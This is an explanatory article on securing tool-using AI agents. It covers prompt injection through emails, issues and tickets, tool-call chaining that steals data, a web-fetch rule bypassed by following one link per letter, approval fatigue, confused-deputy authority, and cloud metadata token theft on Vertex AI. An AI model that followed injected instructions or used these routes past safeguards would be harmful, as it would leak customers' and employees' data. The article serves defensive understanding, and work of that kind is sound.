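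If an attacker sent the shop 250 emails, its staff might notice. The attacker can avoid this by practising elsewhere, on their own account with the same model or even on a different model. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their contest on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. One entrant's template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation, needed only small changes to work in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. An attacker with a template like that might need to send the shop only one email, so the shop's logs would show a single attempt.

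## How does a hijacked agent turn words into actions?

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email about a late parcel, telling the shop's support agent to email the records of the 20 orders placed just before that parcel's order to an outside address, and the model follows it. The agent's program still has to turn the model's output into requests that the order table and the mail server will accept.

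### From a sentence to a request

To send the orders, the model writes a call to the send-email tool with an address, a subject and a body. The program checks that the tool exists, that no required input is missing and that each input has the type specified in the schema. The attacker's address passes because it is as well formed as any customer's. The tool then logs in with the shop's credential and sends the message to the mail server.

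A hijacked agent can use the error from a failed call to try again, just as any other agent can. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers must validate all inputs, and applications should return errors such as a badly formatted date to the model so that it can correct the call.

None of these steps checks whether the call serves the agent's task, which is to answer a question about a parcel. The program could check this after parsing the call and before running the tool, since every call has to pass through that point. An MCP server is a worse place for the check because it receives the tool's name and inputs but not the conversation. It can test whether an address is valid, but not whether anyone asked for mail to go there.

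Few agents have a check on whether a tool call serves the task. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) note in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* that existing frameworks let developers limit which tools an agent has, but not set detailed rules for how it uses them. One reason such checks are rare is that someone must first state what the task permits, whereas the tool's schema already defines the form a call must take.

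Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, uses a second model to judge whether the user authorised each action. The second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see tool results, because they can contain injected text, or the agent's own explanations, because they might persuade it to approve. In most of the wrong approvals that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

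This check would be harder for the shop, because the customer's email is both the task and the untrusted text. In Claude Code, the task comes from a developer and the suspicious text comes from somewhere else. A checker that treated the email's sender as the user would find that the user did ask for the 20 orders. The shop would have to give it a rule, such as that customers may receive only their own orders.

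### How permitted calls add up to harm

The look-up tool accepts only an order number, but if the shop numbers its orders consecutively, the model can count down from the customer's own order and make 20 look-ups, each with a valid number. With one call to read the email and one to send the results, the theft takes 22 calls, and the program would accept any one of them as part of an honest reply.

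Data passes from one tool call to the next through the shared list of messages. Each order that the tool returns stays in the list, so the model can copy all 20 into one email. An ordinary operating system stops one program from reading another's memory, and programs exchange data only through explicit channels. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate equivalent in the four agents they studied, so one tool's output could influence how the agent used the next.

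A chain of tool calls can also get around a rule that each call obeys. Claude's web-fetch tool refuses addresses that the model has composed, which stops a page with injected instructions from getting the model to write private data into an address and visit it. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes how Ayush Paul got past this rule. The tool did follow links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a site with a link for each letter and told the agent to find the user's profile by spelling out the user's name. Each link was permitted, and the order of the visits gave Paul the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

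A check can cover the order of an agent's tool calls as well as each call. AgentGuardian, a system built by Abaev and colleagues, records the order in which an agent's tools run during a trial period and afterwards permits only the sequences it has recorded. This would block email from an agent that had never sent any during the trial. The shop's agent normally reads email, looks things up and sends email, so the theft follows a sequence that AgentGuardian would permit. AgentGuardian also learns patterns for inputs, such as email addresses within the organisation, but the shop's customers all have outside addresses, so the agent could not be limited to internal ones. A limit on the number of look-ups per email would work better for the shop.

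### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. MCP makes it easy to combine them by accident, because users can connect tools from many sources without considering what they do together. The shop's agent has all three even without its order table, because its mailbox holds other customers' messages as well as the attacker's, and the agent can send mail.

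The shop could take away the agent's access to private data by removing the look-up tool and letting it read only the message that has just arrived. A hijacked agent would then have almost nothing to steal, but the agent also couldn't tell customers where their parcels are. A better compromise would be for the program to fetch the orders that belong to the sender's address and give the agent only those. An attacker would then receive only their own orders, and if they forged another customer's address, the program would reply to that customer.

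Removing untrusted content is harder, because answering strangers' emails is the agent's job. The shop could replace email with a web form that takes an order number and a choice from a menu. Even then, an order record might include a delivery note that the customer typed, and the look-up tool would bring that text into the agent's context.

To remove outward communication, the shop could let the agent write drafts and have an employee send them. Letting the agent reply only to the person who wrote in would be easier but wouldn't help, because the attacker is that person and would receive the orders in the reply. The limit also has to be enforced in the program's code. The four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested are built around replying to whoever contacts them, yet the researchers got all four to message other people.

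Willison thinks outward communication is generally the easiest of the three to remove. In 2026, OpenAI added Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outbound network requests. Injected text can still make an answer wrong, but the attacker has fewer ways to get data out.

The trifecta tests only for data theft, so an agent that passes it can still do damage. If the shop gave its agent a refund tool but removed its access to the order table and the rest of the mailbox, a hijacked agent couldn't steal other customers' data but could still pay the attacker.

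### Three demonstrations

Developers keep code on GitHub in public or private repositories, and anyone can open an issue, a note that reports a problem, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones. The researchers opened an issue on the game that contained an injection. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus, connected through GitHub's official MCP server, to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue and the private repositories, then put private information in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. Anyone could read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

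Nobody had tampered with a tool, and Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code. A single server provided all three parts of the trifecta. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that works because it compares each call with earlier ones. The company sells agent security, and it describes a successful run but gives no success rate. Newer models resist injection much better, according to the 2026 figures, but an injection that succeeds can still use the same chain.

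*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar scenario from General Analysis. A developer asks Cursor, a coding assistant connected to a Supabase database, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, written by an attacker, contains instructions to read a private table of integration tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. If the assistant complies, the attacker can read the tokens by opening their own ticket.

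According to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, the customer in this scenario could only create tickets and messages, and the human support worker had no access to sensitive tables, but the developer's assistant could run any query on any table. The attacker's text therefore did no harm until the assistant, which had the most powerful account in the system, loaded it.

Willison notes that Supabase's read-only mode removes this way out, because the assistant can no longer write to the ticket. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) still calls injection the main concern in read-only mode. A coding assistant often has other tools that could carry the data out. Supabase also tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data, the live data of real customers.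 The company reported that it knew of no customer that had suffered a leak through MCP.

Bodea and colleagues tested five attacks. Their system, Omega, puts a policy engine between the agent and its tools. The engine checks the server, function, inputs and number of calls against written rules, and returns an error if a call breaks one. It runs outside the agent, which can't read or change the rules. The researchers planted an injection in the context of an agent built on GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model, and gave it 20 user requests for each attack, repeated ten times.

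| User's request | What the injected text added | Success without rules | Rule that blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show my access keys | Email them to an outside address | 99.5% | List of permitted addresses |
| Buy a guitar | Buy a second one | 90% | One purchase per task |
| Read a log file | Read another, forbidden file first | 100% | List of permitted files |
| Read a log file | Show the user's credentials first | 99.5% | No use of tools that the rules don't name |
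| Transfer $125 | Add $1,000 to the amount | 100% | User must confirm |

With the rules on, every attack failed. The researchers wrote each rule with the attack in mind and used mock tools, so the result shows that the engine enforces its rules but doesn't show that a shop would have thought to write them. Without the rules, attacks succeeded far more often than in the public contests, partly because the researchers placed the injected text in the model's context themselves and used a weaker model. Blocking calls only partly restored the agent's work. It completed 99% of requests without an injection, 71.2% with one, and 81% with an injection and the rules on.

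Rules about format or destination can't catch the altered transfer, because $125 and $1,125 are both valid payments to the right seller. Bodea and colleagues therefore ask the user, and their 0% result for that attack assumes that the user notices the changed amount.

### Tools that widen control

A tool that runs code can bypass the limits on all of an agent's other tools. By default, Google's coding tool Antigravity blocks access to certain files that a project's settings exclude. Willison describes a test by PromptArmor in which text on a web page told the agent to collect cloud credentials from one of these files. The restriction blocked two of the agent's file-reading tools but didn't cover its tool for running commands, which the agent then used to read the file. Running code can also let an agent download and run other programs. Pirch and colleagues planted a skill that downloaded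 a program and ran it immediately. It worked on three of the four agents, and the test didn't apply to the fourth.

An attacker can gain even more control if one tool server works for many people. Suppose the shop ran an MCP server that stored mailbox tokens for 40 employees and had to choose one for each call. If the server chose by the employee name in the call's inputs, a hijacked agent could name a colleague and read that person's mail. Choosing by the login that accompanies the request would prevent this. Servers may also issue reference numbers for things like shopping baskets. Because anyone might learn such a number, the Model Context Protocol specification advises the server to check on every call that the caller may use that basket. An attacker who took over the server itself would have all 40 tokens.

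An agent that serves several people can also leak data between them. Pirch and colleagues found that one user could extract data from another user's session in all four agents they tested. They ran most tests on an open-weight model and repeated them with other models on IronClaw, the agent designed with the most emphasis on security. The attack on another user's session didn't succeed on IronClaw with GPT-5.5 within their budget.

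Some agents pass tasks to other agents. If the shop's support agent could ask an accounts agent to issue refunds, the accounts agent would receive the request where a user's instruction normally goes. As Anthropic explains, the task then looks fully authorised, even if the first agent took it from a stranger's email. Claude Code therefore checks a task when one agent hands it to another, while it can still compare the task with what the user wanted.

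An injection can also pass from a sub-agent back to the agent that called it. A sub-agent with a harmless task may read an injected web page halfway through and return a result that contains the attacker's instructions. Claude Code reviews the sub-agent's actions before passing on its result, but if it finds a problem it only adds a warning. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "prompt infection" for malicious instructions that spread between agents. Each agent may have different tools, so an injection that could do nothing through the first agent can do harm when it reaches the third.

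### What approval prompts catch

The simplest way to check the purpose of a tool call is to ask a person to approve it first. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before calling it, so they can notice data being sent to the wrong place. This works best when a call looks wrong by itself, like an email containing 20 orders to an unfamiliar address. In the GitHub demonstration, Claude Desktop asked for confirmation by default, so the attack could work only if the owner had chosen to always allow the calls or approved them without reading them.

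Many people approve without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, the second-model check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

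The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing approval prompts with auto mode. But the decline over a session fits a warning from Supabase, which recommends keeping prompts on but expects users to tire of them.

Users can also give approval in advance. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule that let the agent run an interpreter, a program that executes code in a language such as Python. In practice, such a rule lets the agent run almost any command.

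Even an attentive person can miss harm that the approval prompt doesn't show. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch a helper program before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the theft happens inside the helper. A prompt to approve one look-up also doesn't show that it is the fifteenth of 20. The shop's agent also works at night, when there may be nobody to approve its actions.

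Anthropic found that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its individual requests. A plan lists the steps together, which may make an odd one easier to notice. But an agent usually writes its plan before it reads the email or web page that carries the injection, so the approved plan won't include the calls the attacker wants.

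## Whose authority does the agent act under?

Unless they are refused, a hijacked agent's calls go to the order table and the mail server, neither of which receives the email that prompted the calls. Each checks the identity on the request and what that identity is allowed to do. How much the attacker gets therefore depends on whose identity the agent's program uses.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

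In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into code the machine can run. Tymshare wanted the compiler to record which language features people used, so it gave it a licence to write files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the company's billing file.

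Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file, despite having no right to change it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that directory. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy could not find a line of code to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare granted the licence. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and the licence, but no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for a given file.

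Making the compiler reject the billing file's name would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and more would be added. Tymshare instead let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, so a request to open the billing file under the customer's authority would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. Under that design, a customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a name, so a customer without a capability for the billing file cannot direct the compiler's output there.

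### From the compiler to the agent

An agent that serves many people can make the same mistake. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it with a set R of permitted pairs, each made up of a requester and a resource. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource s for which

(user, s) ∉ R but (agent, s) ∈ R

For example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, and it answers. The employee gets the data without using a prompt injection or a jailbreak.

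This definition doesn't cover every attack by a stranger. Suppose the shop's manager, who may see every order, asks the agent to summarise the day's email, and one message hides a request for 20 orders. The manager and the agent both have permission to read those orders, so the request passes the test. The test doesn't cover the sender, who never logged in. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as a way for untrusted content to borrow the human user's authority.

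Tymshare's remedy is also harder to apply to an agent. The compiler's programmer knew which lines wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, and could choose the right authority for each. A model can't reliably separate the shop's rules from strangers' text or identify which of them led to a call, so code outside the model has to choose the authority.

One agent can also be a confused deputy for another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that developers don't generally train models to question the authority behind a prompt, so an agent that has a permission may use it on behalf of an agent that lacks it.

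### Four ways to give an agent authority

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al.), the internet standard RFC 8693, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When a program impersonates a user, the service receiving the request can't tell the program from the user. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity and acts openly on the user's behalf. Today's agents use both, as well as accounts that don't belong to the current user or anyone else in the conversation.

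| Arrangement | Identity the data store checks | What an attacker inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent borrows the user's token | The user | The part of that user's access that the token covers |
| Agent has its own service account | The agent, whoever is asking | Everything the account can reach |
| Agent uses its creator's credentials | The creator, whoever is asking | The creator's access through the connected tools |
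| One token names both user and agent | The user and the agent | What that token allows until it expires |

When an agent acts with a user's borrowed token, hijacking that user's session doesn't expose data that only other users can see. But the data store's logs record the agent's actions under the user's name, so an investigator can't easily tell them from the user's own.

With a service account, by contrast, the logs name the agent but not the person it was serving, and an administrator can disable the account without locking out an employee. The shop's agent reads the order table through a service account. Because every request arrives under the same name, the table's permissions can't block a look-up of another customer's order. Only the agent's program can check that the order belongs to the customer it is serving.

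Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, can give each agent its own identity. According to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, publishing an agent attaches scopes to that identity for the connectors the agent uses. Microsoft currently enforces those scopes at runtime only in Microsoft Teams.

Copilot Studio also lets people build agents that run on their creator's credentials. Microsoft warns that users of such an agent may retrieve information or perform actions that only the creator's account permits. By default, creators may choose between their own credentials and the user's. Simon Maxwell-Stewart of the security company BeyondTrust says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that each tool's connection is initially set to use the creator's credentials. If a finance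 director built an agent this way and published it in Teams, a junior employee could use the director's access by chatting with it.

An administrator can instead require every user to sign in. But agents that start on a schedule or run in the background then fail, because nobody is there to sign in. The shop's agent works at night, so it would stop. This is probably one reason companies keep stored credentials even when they know the risk.

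### How token exchange combines two identities

Suppose a shop employee asks the support agent about an order, and the shop uses token exchange with delegation.

1. The employee signs in, and the agent's program receives a token that represents the employee.
2. The program sends this token to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. It adds a credential of its own, the name of the order table and the scope it wants.
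3. The server checks the request against its policy and issues a new token, with the employee as the subject and the agent as the actor.
4. The program presents the new token to the order table, which can apply the limits on both.

In the standard's example, the new token is valid for one minute. The standard lets the authorisation server decide whether the new token has a narrower scope than the original. The server may also issue an impersonation token, which doesn't name the agent. When agents pass work to other agents, the token can list the whole chain, but Muruaga points out that recording the chain doesn't reduce the authority of anyone in it. Revoking the employee's original token doesn't automatically cancel the new one.

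Implementations may also record the agent differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal to the body that publishes internet standards, notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegation across the common kinds of token.

An attacker who only steers the model is limited to what the program's current token allows. If the attacker took over the program itself, they could collect and exchange the tokens of every employee signed in at the time. Token exchange also requires a signed-in user. The shop's customers write by email, and a sender's address doesn't prove identity, so the shop would have to ask them to sign in on its website before it could use token exchange for them.

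### The overlap rule

The agent's effective permission should be the overlap of what the user may do (U), what the agent may do (A) and what the task needs (T):

effective permission = U ∩ A ∩ T

Suppose a customer signs in and asks the agent about one parcel. The customer is allowed to see only their own 40 orders. The agent has permission to see 2 million, though it needs only one to answer. The table compares this customer with a manager who asks the same question but is allowed to see every order.

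| What limits the request | Orders in reach when the customer asks | Orders in reach when the manager asks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shared service account only | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| User and agent | 40 | 2,000,000 |
| User, agent and task | 1 | 1 |

If the agent uses a shared account, an attacker posing as an ordinary customer can have it look up 20 other people's orders, and the order table will return them all. A check on the user's own permissions would block all 20 lookups. If the attacker is the signed-in customer, the agent could then reveal only what they could already see.

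The check on the user doesn't protect the orders when the manager is using the agent, because the manager has permission to read every order. If a stranger's email hijacks the agent then, only the limit on the task stops the attacker from reading the other 1,999,999 orders. The limit on the agent matters when the user can read data that the agent doesn't need for its job. If the manager can also read payroll records, the support agent still can't, so nobody can steal them through it.

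Muruaga applies this to chains of agents. A scope consists of permitted resources, action types and data classes, along with a list of forbidden combinations. When one agent passes work to another, the receiving agent gets only what both the incoming scope and its own role allow, and it is bound by the forbidden combinations in both. Authority can therefore shrink along the chain but never grow. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise requires an agent to pass on only the access a sub-task needs. If the shop's agent asked a second agent to track a parcel, the second agent would need the tracking number but not the order table.

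The task is the hardest of the three limits to define. Companies already keep lists of what users and programs may do, but a request like "triage these tickets" gives a goal without specifying which records or recipients it covers. Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary OAuth scopes can't express such limits. A scope for reading files doesn't specify which files the task needs or when the task ends. The Rich Authorization Requests extension can carry the details of one transaction, but someone still has to turn the request into those details.

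If the model did that from the text of an email, the attacker would help set the limit. In Muruaga's design, the person who starts the session declares the task before the agent runs. The shop could do this by having signed-in customers click on an order in a list of their own orders.

Declaring the task in advance gets harder when the agent has to explore. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user grants it authority. If a customer writes "my last parcel is late" without giving an order number, the agent would need to see the dates of all 40 orders to find the right one. The program could then limit it to the full record of that order.

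The rule also has to apply separately to each system the agent uses. Zhou and Zhang explain that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. For the shop's send-email tool, the task should allow only one recipient, the customer who asked. Even then, the overlap limits each request but not the combined effect of several permitted requests, so Muruaga also forbids certain combinations.

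### Tokens that carry too much authority

A developer can break the rule by passing a token on unchanged. Suppose the shop's program sends the employee's mailbox token to the outside supplier that tracks parcels, and the supplier forwards it to another service. Each company that receives the token could then use it on the mailbox. The mail server would accept the token because it is genuine, and would not apply the supplier's limits or the task's limits.

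The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids token passthrough. Its *Security Best Practices* uses this term for an MCP server accepting a token that was not issued for it and passing that token to another service. Each token should have an audience, meaning the service it is for. An MCP server must reject any token issued for a different audience, and it must get a separate token to call another service. Passthrough may also cause the final service's logs to show the wrong source, which makes an intrusion harder to investigate.

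Tokens that last too long break the rule because their authority continues after the task ends. If answering a question about a parcel takes one minute, even the one-hour lifetime that the OAuth standard allows for leaves a thief 59 minutes to use the token after the task is done. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore recommends short-lived access tokens. Permissions can also change during a long task, and a check made only at the start would miss this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that such changes must interrupt the agents at work. It also describes orphaned agents, which keep running after someone has shut down the agent that started them.

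Access that employees grant a tool by clicking "allow" stays in place until someone revokes it, often long after they have stopped using the tool. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports this finding from Nudge Security, a company that monitors its customers' use of AI tools. In the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, attackers used stolen tokens from such grants to take data from hundreds of companies.

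Static keys, which have no task or user attached and often no expiry date, are worse still. Okta's *Securing agentic AI* found that only 5% of the security applications connecting to Microsoft Copilot used OAuth 2.0 to do so. Okta sells identity software, and the sample covers one kind of application, but the finding suggests that many companies haven't adopted even ordinary scoped tokens.

A consent screen can also request more access than a task needs. When an MCP server doesn't specify which scopes an operation needs, the agent's application requests every scope the server lists. An employee who wants help with one parcel may then have to approve reading, sending and deleting all mail, or give up on the tool. The approval applies to the application rather than to a single task, so the model can use that access for whatever it does next.

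The protocol's guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and requesting more when an operation needs them. This keeps access closer to what the task requires but means more prompts. Since most people approve almost every prompt they see, a developer who asks too often may still accumulate broad access through repeated approvals.

In one attack, the user never sees a consent screen. Some MCP servers connect many applications to an outside service but register there under a single name. Once a user has agreed, the service may store a cookie in the browser to remember that consent. An attacker registers an application with the MCP server and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives a code that they can exchange for access as that user. The MCP server is the confused deputy, and the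 attack doesn't involve a language model. To prevent it, the server must ask for consent separately for each application.

### Why authentication still succeeds

During a hijacking, authentication still correctly identifies the account making each request. When the shop's agent emails 20 stolen orders to an attacker, it reads the order table with the real service account and sends the email with the real mailbox token. The order table's log records 20 successful look-ups and the mail server's log records one sent message, so an alarm for failed logins would not go off.

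Stronger authentication mainly helps against stolen credentials. Unlike bearer tokens, some newer tokens require the sender to prove it holds a secret key, so a copied token alone is useless. But a hijacked agent's program has both the token and the key. Surapani and colleagues write that such proof doesn't show that the model chose the tool for an authorised purpose.

The authorisation check can also pass if the account's permissions are broad enough. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes failures that a system's permissions formally authorise but the organisation did not intend. The shop never meant to let a stranger read other customers' orders, but the service account's role permits reading any order, and the order table has no check that reflects the shop's intention.

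### How many agents and machine accounts there are

Machine identities far outnumber human ones, but estimates of the ratio vary widely. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of 2,930 cybersecurity leaders, found 109 machine identities for every human one. The 2025 edition, CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025), reported a lower ratio. Kurtz and Krawiecka's *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites ratios from more than 80 to as many as 144. These ratios include service accounts and automated workflows as well as agents, so they don't show how many agents there are.

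The companies in the Palo Alto Networks survey expected their number of agents to grow by 85% within a year. According to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*, they also expected machine identities to grow by 77% and human identities by 56%. If those two forecasts held, the ratio of machine to human identities would rise to about 124 to 1.

Nudge Security counted agents directly in its customers' systems. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms, often with the credentials of the employee who set them up. An agent's access could stay the same after that employee changed jobs within the company. Security software on employees' laptops misses these agents because they run on the platforms' own servers.

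Few companies give agents separate identities. AlgeriaTech reports that in a 2026 survey by Gravitee, an AI security vendor, 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent entities with their own credentials and audit trail. For authentication between agents, 45.6% relied on shared keys, which can't be used to tell which agent made a request.

SpyCloud, another security company, surveyed 750 cybersecurity staff. Infosecurity Magazine's *NHIs Now the Number One Corporate Entry Point for Hackers* reports that respondents traced 31% of intrusions to machine identities and 17% to social engineering, such as phishing. The 31% includes service accounts, keys and tokens of every kind, so we can't tell from it how often attackers came in through an agent. Although 95% of the organisations believed they could see their machine identities well enough, only 36% monitored them.

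All these companies sell security products, and most of the figures are self-reported. Still, the Palo Alto Networks survey found that most organisations could explain what their agents were for, but far fewer could define what those agents could access. An organisation can't apply the overlap rule without knowing its agents' permissions.

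## How far into the cloud does the agent's identity reach?

The overlap rule limits only the requests that the shop's program makes through its tools. Any code that an attacker runs on the same machine can use the machine's attached service account directly, for everything the account's roles allow. In the shop, that includes reading all 30 storage buckets, although none of the agent's three tools opens a bucket.

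### Credentials without a password

A program that starts by itself at night has nobody to type a password, and a password stored in a file is easy to copy. Cloud providers therefore offer a metadata service, which each rented machine can contact at an internal address. Once an administrator has attached a service account to the machine, programs running on it can get the account's credentials from this service.

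1. The program sends a request to the metadata service. The request contains no password, because the provider already knows which machine it comes from.
2. The metadata service returns an access token for the attached account. In the example that Google Cloud gives, the token lasts 3,599 seconds, one second short of an hour.
3. The program sends the token with its requests to storage, databases and other cloud services, which treat them as requests from the account.

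The shop never has to store or replace a password, but the only proof of identity is that a program is running on the machine. The metadata service therefore can't distinguish the shop's program from one that an attacker has started.

By default, the token carries every scope that the administrator set for the account on that machine. A program can request a narrower token, but an attacker's code can still request the full one. Despite the one-hour limit, the attacker can copy the token to another computer and use it there until it expires, because bearer tokens work for whoever holds them. As long as their code keeps running on the original machine, they can also fetch a new one.

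Someone who only steers the shop's agent with an email can't reach the metadata service, because the agent's tools only read email, look up orders and send email. An attacker could reach it through a tool that runs code, a planted skill, or a flaw in the agent's framework that lets them run a program. A tool that fetches web addresses can also be risky, because its requests come from the machine itself. An intruder obtained cloud credentials by a similar route in the 2019 Capital One breach. Google's metadata service rejects requests that lack a particular header, which stops most simple fetching tools.

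Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses the same design in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. An execution role takes the place of the attached service account, and each agent session normally runs in its own small virtual machine. AWS's *runtime security best practices* warns that "any code or actor" inside that machine can obtain the role's credentials. According to AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, this works the same way in every network mode, so restricting an agent's internet access doesn't restrict its access to credentials.

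Customers can also run several agents on one rented machine. AWS warns that any code on that machine can then read the credentials of every agent there. AWS's *runtime instances security* says more loosely that code can read "the credentials available to it", but it also recommends giving each role only the permissions its agent needs.

### A test agent on Google's Vertex AI

How much an attacker can do with such a token depends on the account behind it. *Double Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, measured this on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems. Vertex AI's Agent Engine runs customers' agents on machines that Google manages. The customer supplies the agent's code and can choose the account it runs under. By default, that account is a service agent, a service account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services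 can work in a customer's project.

The researchers built an agent with Google's development kit and gave it a tool that requests the service agent's credentials from the metadata service. Once they had deployed the agent, any call to it triggered the tool. The agent's reply contained the access token, along with the name of the project, the account and the token's scopes. The researchers then used the token outside the agent.

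In the customer's project, the token let them list every storage bucket and read every file. The service agent's default role included four storage permissions, two for viewing and listing buckets and two for reading and listing the files in them. None of the four allows changing or deleting files, but they applied to the whole project, including buckets unrelated to the agent. The shop's administrator made the same grant by mistake, whereas on Vertex AI it was the default.

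The token also worked on parts of Google's own systems. Google keeps the software that runs Agent Engine as container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The deployment logs showed the name of a restricted store of these images. Ordinary accounts in the customer's project couldn't open it, but the service agent's token could, and the researchers downloaded the images at the core of Agent Engine. They could also list many other restricted images they hadn't known about. In the Google-managed project that hosted their agent, they found a set-up file naming internal Google projects and buckets. They tried to open one of those buckets and failed.

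SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* describes the access to Google's project as "unrestricted", which is a stronger claim than the study makes. The researchers saw proprietary code, which might help someone search for other flaws. The open buckets are the greater worry for customers.

Unit 42 tested what an attacker gains from controlling an agent's code. The researchers wrote and deployed the malicious agent themselves, so the study doesn't show how an attacker would get that control. They suggest that an attacker could publish a ready-made agent for developers to install, which is plausible because planted skills have worked on other agents. They didn't test whether developers would install one, or try to hijack a legitimate agent through injected text.

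The token's scopes included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't edit the list. This looks alarming, but the scopes alone didn't open anyone's mail. Google checks the token's scopes and the account's permissions separately, and a request has to pass both:

what a token can do = its scopes ∩ the account's permissions

By default, the service agent has no permission to access a company's Workspace data, meaning the mail, calendars and documents in Google's office suite. Unit 42 considers this an effective barrier but still criticises the scopes, because permissions granted later could make them usable.

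Being able to alter the images that Google uses to run agents would have been much worse, because it could have affected other customers. Unit 42 raised this with Google, which confirmed that the service agent can't change production images and that nobody can override the controls that prevent it. Unit 42 also noticed that the platform stored their agent's code as a pickle file, a Python format that can run commands when a program opens it. Someone who altered that file might be able to run their own code in the agent's environment and keep a way back in, though Unit 42 didn't test this.

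Google responded mostly by revising its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account and grant that account only the permissions the AI agent needs. Google has since changed the deployment process in its development kit, so the researchers' published code may no longer work without changes. Unit 42 doesn't report any reduction in the default role's permissions.

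### The same account from a weaker starting point

Deploying an agent takes some authority in a company's cloud, so an attacker who can do that may not need the service agent at all. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber looked at what an attacker with less authority could do, either an employee with few permissions or an intruder who had stolen that employee's login.

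On Agent Engine, the researchers began with permission to update an existing agent. They hid code in a currency conversion tool, and when someone next used the tool, the code gave them control of the machine behind the agent. They then requested the service agent's token from that machine. An update normally involves uploading the agent's new code to a storage bucket, but a public bucket in any account works, so the attacker needed no permissions on the company's storage. The token let the researchers read every bucket in the project. The four storage permissions they list are the same ones Unit 42 reported two months later. They could also read users' chats with the company's agents, and the service agent's role gave them full access to the agents' stored memories, so an attacker could plant false ones.

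Attacking Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads large AI jobs over a group of machines, required even less access. Shparaga and Hasson found that a person with the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role could click a link in Google's web console and get a command line with full control of the group's main machine. A different service agent is attached to that machine, and the agent's token gave read and write access to storage buckets, logs and data in BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large tables.

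In this case the scopes protected the customer. The service agent's role included permission to obtain tokens for other service accounts, which would have let an attacker take over those accounts too. Google's systems blocked such operations because the token's scopes didn't cover them. On Agent Engine, the scopes included Gmail, but there was no matching permission. In both cases one of the two checks was far too broad, and the customer depended on the other.

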